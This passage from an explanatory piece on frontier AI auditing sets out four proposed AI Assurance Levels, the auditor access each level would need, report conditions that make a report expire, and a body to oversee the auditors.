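Any staged system is vulnerable to a provider whose false evidence looks complete. Random deep checks would help. If a regulator examined everything in one audit out of ten, chosen at random, a bank that supplied false records every year for five years would face a 41 per cent chance of at least one such examination (1 − 0.9⁵). Article 74 doesn't allow random checks of source code, which regulators may examine only as a last step.

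### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most advanced models. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an interest in the scheme because they would carry out such audits.

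- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all advanced AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor looks at risks across the company as well as at single models. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
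- **AAL-3** reduces the remaining assumptions further. Brundage and colleagues don't consider it feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Access should grow with the level. It can include model internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and an account of how the company uses its computing power. Secretly training a second model would take a great many chips, so a complete account of how the company used its chips could reveal that the auditor hadn't seen everything.

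METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. OpenAI's arrangements give evaluators some deep technical access, but each covers a small area. As thezvi points out, none of the four arrangements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as an audit of the whole company would have to.

The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings at the time of the audit. Because findings can become outdated, Brundage and colleagues want every report to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when one of them fails. For the loan system, the conditions might be that the bank hasn't retrained the model and that the mix of applicants has stayed roughly the same. Automated monitoring would check for fast changes, such as a shift in an API's answers, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

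They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises US accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

AAL-4 is the only level meant to settle the question of faithfulness. It is not currently achievable, partly because an auditor would have to verify both which model is in use and that the records are complete. Attested hardware could help an auditor verify the model but not detect missing records.
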